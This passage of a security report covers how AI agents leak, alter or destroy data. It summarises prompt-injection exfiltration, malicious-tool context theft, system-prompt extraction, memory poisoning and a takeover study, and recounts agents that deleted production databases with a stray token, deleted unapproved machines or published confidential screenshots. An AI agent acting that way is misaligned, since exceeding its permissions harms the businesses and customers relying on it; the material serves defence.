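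PromptArmor found that data could still get out after an administrator turned off Rovo's web search for the whole organisation, because the setting didn't remove all of Rovo's access to the web. The user saw an ordinary answer and no sign of the theft. PromptArmor told Atlassian about the flaw on 23 May. Atlassian acknowledged the report but sent nothing further in more than two months, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in such findings, but it showed the stolen text arriving in its own logs.

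EchoLeak and the Rovo flaw are demonstrations, with no publicly known victims. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had sent training and test data, some of it from real users, to outside services. No attacker was involved. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports that OpenAI found 53 instances in which agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites. The links were unlisted, but anyone who had one could open it.

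The agents had access to the images because OpenAI uses some customers' data to train its models. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company trains on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, but excludes business data by default. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI's Rogue AI Agents Leaked 53 ChatGPT Images* (2026), OpenAI removes names, contact details and metadata (hidden information such as when and where someone took a photo) from user data before training. Three insiders warned that this process could miss identifying information. Removing names from a file also doesn't hide a face or anything else in the image that could identify someone.

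OpenAI had not said what the images showed or whether they depicted real people. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026), it was also unclear whether the 53 were images or users, some of whom might have uploaded several images. The number of people affected is therefore uncertain, as is whether the leak meets the definition of personal data theft used here, which requires an identifiable person. Removing names may also make it harder for OpenAI to find and tell those affected.

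OpenAI said it had worked with the hosting sites to remove most of the images and was still trying to remove the rest. It also paused training and expected its review to take months, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (2026).

Most companies' files stayed out of this incident because business data was excluded, but an agent that a company runs itself could still cause a similar leak. Conrad Stosz, a researcher at Transluce, told Mills that an agent with access to sensitive information could plausibly reveal some of it while carrying out an employee's instruction.

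### Leaks with no forbidden step

Each case so far had a moment when data went somewhere it should not have. An agent can also disclose personal data through a series of actions that are each allowed.

At a hypothetical company, managers may ask an HR agent for a team's average salary but not for anyone's individual salary. On Monday, a manager asks about a team of five, and the agent answers £50,000. One member leaves on Wednesday. On Friday, the manager asks again, and the agent answers £48,000 for the remaining four. The team's total salary has fallen from £250,000 (5 × £50,000) to £192,000 (4 × £48,000). The manager can therefore work out that the person who left earned £58,000, even though the agent followed the rule both times.

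Lahjouji and Colaco call this compositional leakage, which requires combining two or more answers. They distinguish it from inference, where someone can work out an unstated fact from a single answer. Language models are good at inference. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling* (2026) cites research in which models deduced personal attributes from apparently harmless text, and concludes that removing names from long conversations is no longer enough to protect the people in them.

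Compositional leakage can also involve several agents. One might have access to an employee's booked time off, another to a change in the company's insurance cover, and a third to the name of a clinic that sent an invoice. Each fact reveals little alone, but an agent that collects all three may be able to infer that the employee is ill. Lahjouji and Colaco describe a benchmark in which agents needed private information for a shared task. Even the best agents leaked a large part of it while cooperating as intended.

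An agent can also leak personal data by recalling one user's memories while serving another. This can happen without an attacker, but researchers have also extracted other users' records from agents' memories, and attacks can target whole chat histories. The survey found no control that fully meets a company's duty to delete or revoke personal data that an agent has already written to memory.

A reviewer who checks one session at a time will miss these leaks, because the HR agent's Monday and Friday logs each look fine on their own. Of the controls in the survey, only information-flow control covers both leakage by combination and inference across sessions. It labels data by trust and secrecy, keeps the labels attached as the agent uses the data, and blocks actions that would break the rules on where the data may go.

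In the salary example, a label reading "salary data, averages only" would not stop the leak, because it would allow both answers. The system would have to keep a record of what it had told this manager and detect that the second average, combined with the first, reveals a salary. Lahjouji and Colaco also found no benchmark that tests an agent across databases, files, memory and other agents under a single privacy policy. Nobody yet knows how often such leaks happen in ordinary use.

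### Consumer agents with mail and payment accounts

A consumer agent usually serves one person, but it may connect accounts that the person used to keep separate. Someone who links a mailbox, a file store and a bank account gives one agent access to most of their private life, and to messages other people have sent them. The mailbox is particularly sensitive because many services send password-reset links to it.

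Researchers have demonstrated this risk in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that gathers information and writes reports. If a user had connected it to Gmail, a malicious email could make the agent send private data from the inbox to an outside website. The researchers named the flaw ShadowLeak and reported it in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, which found no evidence of a campaign against real users. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the outgoing request might not have appeared in the user's browser or in an employer's monitoring of the user's computer.

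Makers of consumer agents say that restrictions around the model reduce such risks. For ChatGPT agent, an earlier product that combined Deep Research with a browser and a command line, OpenAI limited the command line's network access. OpenAI also says it added safeguards because the agent would reach more users and could run commands. The network limit restricts one route for stealing data, but the agent still has a browser and can connect to services such as Google Drive. A description of safeguards also doesn't show how often they fail.

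Payments need separate limits because each transfer sends information to its recipient as well as money, so an agent can leak data through a payment account. A list of approved payees is an obvious safeguard, but it can also block legitimate payments. In *aiAuthZ*, a strict list reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 100 to 80 percent because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. For a household agent, that might be the first payment to a new plumber.

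A list also fails if the attacker's account is already on it. AgentDojo's bank includes an account that belongs to the attacker in one part of the test and to a legitimate contact in another. *The Same Zero* found no good setting for a list in this case. Every attack using the account passed when it was on the list, and leaving it off blocked a genuine change to the landlord's payment details. A person who approves each new payee could approve a payment to the plumber, but would need to check the landlord's new details by some means other than the message that supplied them.

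### Questions for a reviewer

Before approving an agent that can read personal data, a reviewer should ask:

- How many people's records can the agent open in one session, and how many does a typical task need? Count people, not systems, and include everyone who appears in a mailbox.
- Could the agent look up one record at a time, or does it open whole files?
- Which personal data does the agent see during an ordinary task without the user having asked for it? Agents in the banking tests gave away data of this kind.
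- After an administrator turns off web access, has anyone checked that data can no longer get out? In Rovo's case it could.
- Do the agent's requests leave from the company's network or from the supplier's servers, and who would see them in a log?
- Does the plan depend on the model refusing to disclose something? If so, has anyone tested the refusal with addresses and account details as well as passwords?
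- What does the agent remember between sessions, who else can retrieve it, and can the company delete it for one person?
- Could someone learn from several permitted answers what the agent would refuse to tell them in one?
- Does the supplier train models on the data, and can its own research agents read it?
- If the supplier quotes an attack success rate, does it refer to personal data or to payments, and how many attempts is it based on?

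## Theft of the agent's context

An agent's context holds more than personal data, so an outsider who copies the office assistant's context learns about the firm as well as its customers.

### What each part gives away

Some parts of the context mainly help an attacker plan, while others hurt someone as soon as a stranger reads them.

| Part of the context | What it can reveal | Harm from a leak |
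|---|---|---|
| List of tools | The services a user has connected, which may point to a profession or an employer | Low, mostly useful for planning |
| System prompt | The operator's rules and ways of working | Low, unless it contains a password or customer data |
| Retrieved documents | Whatever the agent has opened | As high as for the most sensitive document |
| Conversation | What the user has typed about health, money, family or work | High |
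| Memories | Facts and summaries from earlier conversations | High, and higher the longer the agent keeps them |

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *ContextLeak* that an attacker could use a tool list to find the tools most worth exploiting. Tool lists are generally low in sensitivity, but one that includes a debt-management service or a glucose monitor is itself private.

Conversations are more sensitive because people explain their circumstances to an agent. Someone who wants help with a letter to an employer may describe a diagnosis and repeat a lawyer's advice, even if neither is recorded in any file.

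Retrieved documents can be just as revealing. In January, Willison (2026) described a flaw in the mail assistant Superhuman AI. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a malicious message could make the assistant send an outsider the content of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones. The assistant could read the whole inbox, and the app allowed connections to an outside site that stored what it received. Superhuman treated the flaw as urgent and fixed it.

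### Why file permissions don't cover it

File permissions control whether a program may open a stored file. They don't protect text already in the agent's context, because the agent was allowed to open the document and the user typed the conversation in directly. When the agent calls a tool, the model writes the tool's input from that text, and the tool receives the input without opening a file.

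A restaurant's booking service needs a date and the number of guests. Google warns that an attacker could confuse an agent into sharing the user's health history during a booking. The service would then hold medical data without having had access to a medical file.

Permissions and encryption still protect stored memories and document collections from a tool that searches the disk for them. But Jia and colleagues found that agents also disclosed their tool lists to a tool that had no access to the files that store them.

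Agents also overshare without an attacker. In CI-Work, a test of 125 simulated office tasks, agents leaked sensitive company data at rates between 16 and 51 percent, according to daily.dev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data*. The agents had trouble separating what a task needed from other material in the same emails, chats and meeting transcripts. More capable models did worse, as did agents told to search more thoroughly. These rates are only a rough guide, because daily.dev is a news aggregator and doesn't explain what they are percentages of.

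### How often agents confided in a malicious tool

Jia and colleagues measured what happens when one of an agent's tools comes from a dishonest supplier. They assume the user has already installed the tool from a public directory. The attacker can't see the user's conversation or other tools, only what the agent sends to the malicious tool.

The main test covered 200 simulated users in ten fields, including medicine, finance and travel. Each user had a request, a conversation history and a list of genuine tools. The table gives the share of tests in which the agent called the malicious tool, grouped by the part of the context the attacker wanted.

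| Model running the agent | User's request | Conversation | Tool list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 67% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63% | 66% | 60% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 71% | 70% | 60% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 82% | 77% | 70% |

A seventh model, Qwen-3-8B, called the tool in 86 to 92 percent of tests, but the researchers had also used that model to prepare the attack.

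An agent that called the tool usually gave away most of what the attacker wanted. The researchers scored how closely the leaked text matched the original. A perfect copy scores 1, and the score falls with each word that has to be added, deleted or replaced to make the two match. Across the six models in the table, users' requests scored between 0.91 and 1.00 and conversations between 0.71 and 0.96.

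For tool lists, the researchers counted how many names the model disclosed. GPT-5.1 called the tool in 85 percent of tests and disclosed 84 percent of the names in those tests. Across all tests, it therefore disclosed about 71 percent of the names (0.85 × 0.84).

The rate was much lower in Claude Code, a product that people use. Running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 20 tools to choose from, it called the malicious one in 22 of 100 cases. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 31 percent. When Claude Code called the tool, the leaked text scored 0.77 for wording and 0.96 on a separate measure of meaning, so a reader would have learned nearly everything. The model, the product and the number of tools all differed from the main test, and any of them could explain the lower rate.

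All these rates apply after someone has installed the malicious tool, and nobody knows how often that happens. In this test, four detectors each screened 200 malicious and 200 genuine tools before installation. They missed at least 97 percent of the malicious tools and wrongly flagged no more than 2 percent of the genuine ones.

The researchers also tested three versions of the older Llama-3-8B that developers had trained to resist prompt injection. The original model called the malicious tool in 34 to 67 percent of tests. Two of the trained versions did so in 10 percent or fewer, while the third was no better than the original. Jia and colleagues attribute the improvement to the two models being worse at using tools in general. Their figures only partly support this. On ordinary tasks, the two models chose the right tool 15 and 17 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the original,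 although the quality of their inputs to the tools fell further. These results are a poor guide to the agents companies would deploy, because the original model also chose the right tool less than a fifth of the time.

### Screenshots that agents published themselves

The leaks that Glow named PixelLeak began with a developer's ordinary request that a coding agent change something on a screen and show colleagues how it looked before and after. GitHub let people attach images to a proposed change through a web browser, but agents work from the command line, where this wasn't possible. Many agents instead put the images in a public repository, where anyone could download them.

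Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that images from a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees contained a utility company's billing records. The images were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer. A financial services firm exposed a withdrawal screen for a named institutional client.

The agents could publish the images because they had permission to create public repositories. In 93 percent of cases, the repository was in an employee's personal GitHub account, which helps explain why security teams missed the images. Heaton (2026) points out in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that checks limited to the company's own GitHub account never cover those repositories, and that scanners for leaked passwords read text and ignore pictures.

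The practice spread at one software vendor, where more than a dozen agents saved it within a week as a "skill", a stored set of instructions for later tasks. They went on to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some of which showed features that were weeks or months from release.

Glow, which sells security software, reproduced the behaviour in its laboratory with Claude Code and the Opus 5 model, but it doesn't report how often agents do this when they have the chance. It didn't name the affected organisations, which it began notifying on 9 September 2026. It recommends searching the personal accounts of everyone who contributes to private code, including people who have left, and having the security team control the settings that let agents work unattended.

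Sometimes an agent sends data to its own supplier without the user intending it. In July 2026, users found that when they ran xAI's coding tool Grok Build in a folder, it could upload the entire folder to the company's servers. According to Willison, one user who had run it in a home folder reported losing control of a password database, documents and photos. xAI disabled the feature, and Elon Musk promised that the company would delete all the uploaded data.

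### Memories and shared sessions

An agent that stores nothing can leak only its current session. If it has long-term memory, a leak can also include what a user said months earlier.

Stored memories increase how much a leak can expose. An employee who consults an assistant five times each working day has about 100 conversations a month. A leak exposes one of them if the assistant has no memory, but could expose facts from about 600 if it has six months of memories. An agent may load only a few memories at a time, which limits a simple leak, but an attacker who can make it search the store could get many more. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* reports that, in August 2025, a security researcher demonstrated the theft of both chat history and stored memories from ChatGPT. The attack worked because ChatGPT would load images from an overly broad list of outside sites. Outsiders can also alter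 memories, which is a separate harm, but theft requires only a way to read them.

Sharing an agent increases the number of people a leak can affect. If eight colleagues use one session in a team chat and one of them connects an unreliable tool, the tool can receive what the other seven have written. Some suppliers also keep several companies' documents in one searchable store. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, warns that attackers may be able to infer what is in another customer's documents in such a store, even when the login controls work.

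Deleting a memory may leave copies of it elsewhere. Google points out that application logs can hold entire interactions, including data the agent fetched with its tools. Coding assistants also keep copies of conversations in project folders, according to ironPeak's *Leaking secrets from the claud* (2026).

### Whether a system prompt can be a secret

Some developers try to keep their system prompts secret because a prompt can represent months of work that a competitor would like to copy, and it may describe rules that an attacker would like to know. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, however, states that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or serve as a security control.

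Tests mostly support OWASP. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, placed a 16-character secret in the system prompts of 363 models. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to persuade each model to reveal it. About eight in ten models revealed it at least once, which doesn't mean that eight in ten attempts succeeded. *Just Ask* (2026), which tested commercial models through ordinary public access, concludes that prompt secrecy "is not achievable with current technology".

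The long instructions of a commercial agent, however, are harder to extract than a single short secret. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that attacks recover less as prompts become longer and more structured, and do worse when the attacker sees only part of the model's output. Yet the paper drew on public collections of leaked prompts, which suggests that many commercial prompts have already leaked.

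Even if an agent's context is hard to extract, it is a poor place to store a password, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also work out many of the rules in a prompt from how the agent behaves, without seeing the wording.

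OWASP gives the example of a bank whose chatbot prompt includes a daily transaction limit of $5,000. A customer who discovers the limit gains very little if the payment system enforces it, but if only the prompt enforces it, the bank has a problem even while the prompt stays hidden. A developer can reasonably try to hide a prompt from competitors, as long as nothing else depends on its secrecy.

OWASP (2026) has since widened the category in its newest list of risks to cover "hidden context", which according to SC Media includes developers' instructions, policy information and technical descriptions of tools. The advice is to assume that outsiders can discover all of it.

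### Limiting what there is to steal

Passwords and keys should stay out of the context. The software that carries out a tool call can add the credential after the model writes the call, so the model never sees it. Access rules belong in the systems that enforce them. Documents are harder to exclude because the agent needs to read some of them, but it can often load one record instead of a whole file. Starting a new session for each client prevents one client's documents from leaking during work for another, as long as the agent's memory is also separate for each client.

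Lahjouji and Colaco explain the usual data protection principle of keeping no more than a stated purpose requires. For an agent's memories, this suggests different retention periods for different facts. The agent can keep a preference for short answers indefinitely, but it should delete a client's medical details when the work for that client ends. The same deadline has to apply to logs and saved transcripts, including the supplier's copies, or deleting the memory achieves little.

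Each tool should receive only the information it needs. OWASP recommends splitting work that needs different levels of access among several agents, each with the fewest privileges its part requires. One agent could then read medical letters without access to outside tools, while another books travel and receives only dates and destinations. Information-flow control can enforce this division automatically. Removing unused tools also helps, because any installed tool could receive the agent's context.

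A check outside the model can also inspect what the agent sends to a tool. Jia and colleagues caution that a strict check may block legitimate work, since tools often need some of the context. A weather service needs only a place and a date, so software can reject anything longer. But a translation service needs the document itself, and no check on length or format can keep it private. The deployer therefore has to decide whether to trust the tool's supplier with every document the agent might send.

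## Changing or destroying sensitive data

The thefts described so far all needed a way to send data out. An agent that edits or deletes records does its damage without one, so cutting off its mail and web access doesn't help.

The harm takes three forms: deletion of data, alteration of data, and corruption of the agent's own memory or of a knowledge base it consults. Alteration leaves a record in place but puts something wrong in it, such as a false account number for a supplier. Corrupting the memory or knowledge base leaves the business records intact but changes how the agent behaves in later sessions.

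An unnoticed change to data can do more harm than a deletion. Clinic staff will notice at once if their patient list disappears, and they can look for a backup. But if an agent changes a few patients' recorded allergies, the staff will keep treating people from the list while each night's backup copies the errors. By the time someone notices, the clinic may have no clean copy left, and it will still have to work out which entries are wrong.

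### Quiet errors in edited documents

Models can damage data without an attacker's involvement. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much damage models do during ordinary editing. They gave models real documents from 52 fields and pairs of editing tasks in which the second task reversed the first. In one pair, the model split a non-profit's ledger into a file for each type of expense, then merged the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so any difference counts as damage. Each test chained ten pairs, or 20 edits.

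The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, corrupted a quarter of the content on average. The average across all 19 models was half. The damage built up slowly. GPT-5.4's score fell from 94.3 percent after two edits to 71.5 percent after 20, so a user who checked only the first result would have missed most of the damage. Giving GPT-5.4 tools for handling files and running code lowered its final score to 68.3 percent. Python code was the only kind of document that most of the models preserved almost perfectly.

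A few large errors caused about 80 percent of the damage, according to eDiscovery Today (2026). If that holds for ordinary office work, a program that compares each new version with the last could catch much of the damage. But the 25 percent figure is a poor forecast for any particular office, because newer models have come out since, the researchers used a basic tool set-up, and few people ask an assistant to restructure a whole ledger 20 times.

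### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. An AI agent deleted the company's production database on Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. To do so, it used a token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains,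 but it gave access to everything in the account. The volume turned out to hold the live data. A single request took nine seconds to delete the database and the backups stored with it.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a backup that was three months old and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newest customers were still in the billing system but missing from the database. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) reports that the reservation system was unavailable for more than 30 hours.

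Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company recovered the database and that the customer was running again with all its data. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* also reports the recovery. Crane wrote his post before the recovery, which probably explains why IANS describes significant gaps in the data and Cyera says some of it was permanently lost.

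### The agent's share, Railway's and the customer's

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so the deletion was a privilege escalation in Ji and colleagues' sense. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had broken its rules and had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This "confession" made headlines, but *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents' stored instructions, warns that a model's explanation of its behaviour may be a justification it produces afterwards.

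The rule the agent quoted also didn't quite apply, because it prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting storage at Railway isn't a git command. Crane blames Cursor for advertising guardrails that did not stop its agent, and concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

Crane criticizes Railway most harshly, because its programming interface (API) deleted a production volume without asking for confirmation, its backups were stored in the same volume as the data, and its tokens had blanket permissions. Railway concedes part of this. Customers who deleted a volume through its dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, while the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and now also delays deleting backups.

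Crane says Railway offered no way to limit tokens. Abdelwahab replies that users could create a narrower token, tied to one project or one environment (such as staging), but admits that the page for creating tokens didn't make this option obvious. Both may be partly right, because those limits restrict where a token works, not what it can do. A token tied to the live project could manage domains there and, going by Railway's description, could also delete the storage. Railway's one option with finer permissions, OAuth, is meant for outside apps, so Crane's demand for tokens limited by operation still stands.

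PocketOS left a token in a file its agent could open, and the token gave access to production. It also relied on backups that, according to Railway's documentation, would be deleted with the volume. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. Customers on Railway's forum were divided. In sungkhum's thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one reply blamed the key in "a random file", while another called the scope of the tokens dangerous.

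The agent made the decision, but Railway and PocketOS determined how much damage that decision could do. Only they could remove the danger with certainty, because nobody can promise that a model will never guess wrongly again. Railway removed the danger from its API within days.

### Replit and the wider record

The case resembles one from July 2025, when an agent made by the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything. The agent said the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. Replit announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

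Written instructions failed in both cases. The Replit agent destroyed a database it was supposed to be working with, and separate databases are a good remedy for that. But PocketOS already had a separate staging environment, and the stray token let the agent get around it. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* notes that OWASP lists the Replit deletion among incidents with no adversary.

To try to count such incidents, Cyera collected 7,246 public records dated between September 2023 and May 2026 from incident databases, the security press, research and online discussions. Claude Opus 4.7 cleaned and sorted the records, and Cyera's researchers reviewed the results by hand. They kept 344 cases relevant to companies. In 188 of these, an AI system did harm without an outside attacker.

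The largest group, 65 incidents, is the deletion of data or code. Another 23 are "silent integrity failures", such as invented records that an agent passed off as real. The ratio is weak evidence of how common the two are, because a company notices immediately when it loses its database but may never discover invented records.

The count shows that agents cause damage unaided, but it is rough. Cyera sells data security products. Its three main categories add up to 218, and it doesn't explain why this differs from its total, though perhaps some incidents fall into more than one category. It also selected incidents loosely, including a private user's cryptocurrency account and a customer database left exposed to the public. Cyera found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a steep rise from December, when coding agents were spreading quickly. Without knowing how many agents were in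 use, nobody can tell whether each one became more dangerous.

The problem persists in newer models. In July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted files and databases without authorisation, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). One developer had given the model full access to his computer. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* also describes a case inside OpenAI. A user approved deleting three named virtual machines (simulated computers). The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three others and deleted the work on them.

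OpenAI tests how well its models preserve users' changes and avoid accidental destruction. According to eWeek, GPT-5.6 did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at leaving protected data alone, so an upgrade can make an agent more capable but also slightly more destructive.

### Poisoned memory

In memory poisoning, an agent saves malicious text, or a false fact from it, and carries it into later sessions. The attack relies on the agent's permission to write its own notes, which owners seldom think of as write access.

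*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) reports attacks on personal agents that read mail and keep long-term memories. An attack counted as a success only if the agent stored a false memory, did not reveal this in its visible replies, and acted differently in a later session because of it. Across 56 test cases, attacks succeeded 87.5 percent of the time against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and 71.4 percent against an agent built with Anthropic's developer kit and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The defences the researchers tried did not reliably stop the attacks.

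Gadgil and colleagues, also in July, found it hard to make coding agents overwrite their own instruction files. They ran only a brief preliminary trial, whereas Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built a system for the purpose, so the two results are compatible. The coding agents may also give their instruction files more privilege than a personal agent gives its everyday notes.

The main experiment in *Bad Memory* began with the malicious text already in the files. Four models worked for a fictional user over three sessions. The researchers recorded whether each model carried out the planted instruction in the first and last sessions, and whether the malicious text was still in the files at the end. The table averages three kinds of attack, with ten trials of each.

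| Model | Agent carried out the instruction | Text still in memory at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 73% |

Opus 4.7 resisted better than most models but almost always left the text in place. It often told the user that an instruction looked malicious and offered to remove it. This caution is sensible because an agent shouldn't delete things unasked, but if the user ignores the warning and later switches to a cheaper model, that model may obey the instruction. GPT-5.2's low score is partly due to inability, since in one of the attacks it accepted the instruction as legitimate but didn't carry it out.

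An agent that warns about an attack may still write unsafe code in the same session. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) gave coding agents tampered project files that encouraged insecure programming. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two-thirds of its final messages to the developer. OpenCode mentioned it almost only in its reasoning, which developers may never read. Some agents that identified the file as an attack still wrote vulnerable code.

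Companies have already tried a mild form of this on the public. In 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 attempts by 31 companies in 14 industries to plant text in AI assistants' memories, according to AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions*. These attempts, which Microsoft calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning", aim to influence what the assistants recommend. Microsoft counted attempts, so the figures don't show how many assistants changed their advice.

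Poisoned memory is hard to investigate because its effects can appear long after the poisoning. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes work by the security vendor Forcepoint on false facts that an agent picks up from a web page and trusts weeks later in an unrelated task. To trace a false fact, the agent's owner needs to know when each memory appeared and where it came from. An agent's memory therefore deserves the same protection as a customer database, including a way to restore an earlier version.

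### What each control would have changed

Suppose employees at the invented 40-person firm make 200 edits a day to its 12,000 customer records. Version C of the assistant, which can edit files and use a command line, could have two accidents. In the first, it deletes every record. In the second, it puts wrong details in 120 records and nobody notices for 40 days. Each row of the table shows how much difference one control makes if the firm has no others.

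| Control | Every record deleted | 120 records quietly altered | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,000 records lost | 120 wrong records, with no originals to compare | |
| Nightly backups out of the agent's reach, kept for 30 days | Up to 200 edits lost, plus the time to restore | No clean copy left | Deletion still happens, but the company loses at most a day's data |
| Version history the agent can't erase | Nothing lost once someone restores the records | Staff can restore each record separately | Deletion still happens, but someone can undo it quickly |
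| Separate credentials for live records, out of the agent's reach | Only a test copy lost | Only a test copy altered | Would very probably have prevented it |
| Read-only access | Can't happen | Can't happen | Would have prevented it only if the agent could find no other token |

Backups protect much better against deletion than against alteration. If the firm had noticed the wrong details after 20 days, it would still have had a clean copy, but restoring all of it would have undone about 4,000 legitimate edits. A change history for each record avoids this, because staff can correct only the 120 records. The agent must also be unable to change the history. Version C works under an employee's account, so if that employee can clear the history, the assistant can too.

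The surest way for PocketOS to prevent the deletion was to keep every credential for the live system off the machine where the agent worked. If staging and production shared the volume, which the agent's own explanation leaves unclear, a token for staging might still have been enough to delete it. Read-only access for the agent's own account would not have helped, because the agent used a different credential. The token it found couldn't have been read-only either, because managing domains requires write access. A token restricted to domains would have stopped the deletion, and an approval prompt that the agent couldn't answer itself might have stopped it too.

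With Railway's 48-hour delay or a recent backup at another provider, the deletion would still have gone ahead but caused only a short interruption. Railway had copies that the agent couldn't reach, and these eventually saved the data, but for more than 30 hours Crane didn't know whether anyone could recover it. IANS recommends regular practice in restoring from backups, from which a company would also learn how long its customers would have to wait.

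## Remote control and interference with running processes

The agent at PocketOS did its damage with a single request. An agent that can run commands or change a machine's settings can also give an outsider remote control of the machine. It can also stop, alter or overload the programs running there, which is called process compromise.

### Why remote control is usually the gravest harm

An attacker who hides instructions in an email has to guess what the agent can reach, and the model may refuse to follow them. With remote control, the attacker can look around the machine and choose each command after seeing the result of the last one. The attacker also no longer needs the model to carry out these commands, so it can't block them by refusing.

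Remote control also makes the other five harms possible. An outsider who controls the agent's machine can copy personal data, alter records and stop programs. They can read saved conversations and settings files, which contain the agent's context and often some facts about the model.

An attacker's access can also outlast the agent's session. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which misled coding assistants created new user accounts, changed login settings and scheduled programs to run later. Such changes stay on the machine after the developer closes or even deletes the assistant.

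Getting an agent to obey one instruction does not give an attacker remote control. In early 2025, Li, Zhou and colleagues got web agents to send fraudulent emails from a user's account (*Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*). To send more, an attacker would have had to mislead the agent again. The researchers also got agents to download and run untrusted files, which is more dangerous because a program can keep running on the attacker's behalf after the agent has finished.

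How much an outsider gains by taking control of a machine depends on the machine. Control of an empty test computer, for example, is worth less than a single email with 12,000 customer records attached.

### The 2025 takeover study

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would install a program that let an outsider operate the computer. They used 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In every setting, one agent could run commands on a standard Linux computer with an ordinary user's rights.

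| Source of the malicious instruction | Models that installed the program at least once |
|---|---|
| The person giving the agent its task | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| A document the agent retrieved for an innocent user | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent that had read such a document | 18 of 18 (100%) |

The document setting is the most relevant to a company, because the attacker only has to get text into a collection that the agent searches. The user would have noticed nothing, because every model that installed the program in this setting also answered the user's question correctly.

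In the third setting, the agent that read the document couldn't run commands, so it passed the request to one that could. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 had all resisted the instruction when it appeared in a document, but carried it out when it came from another agent. OWASP advises splitting work among agents with different privileges, but the split offers little protection if the agent with command-line access carries out whatever the others request.

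The percentages show how many models were vulnerable, not how often attacks succeeded. The researchers tried six versions of the attack on each model, up to three times each, and counted the model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in 18 attempts would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. A model that resisted nine attacks in ten would therefore probably have counted as vulnerable. The study does show that a takeover was possible with every model tested.

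The conditions also favoured the attacker. The agent that ran the commands had a full command line and only minimal security instructions, and the researchers arranged the document to make the agent more likely to retrieve the malicious passage. But full command lines are common in real agents, and Lupinacci and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes misuse even tools built for a single harmless purpose.

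### Coding assistants and their patched flaws

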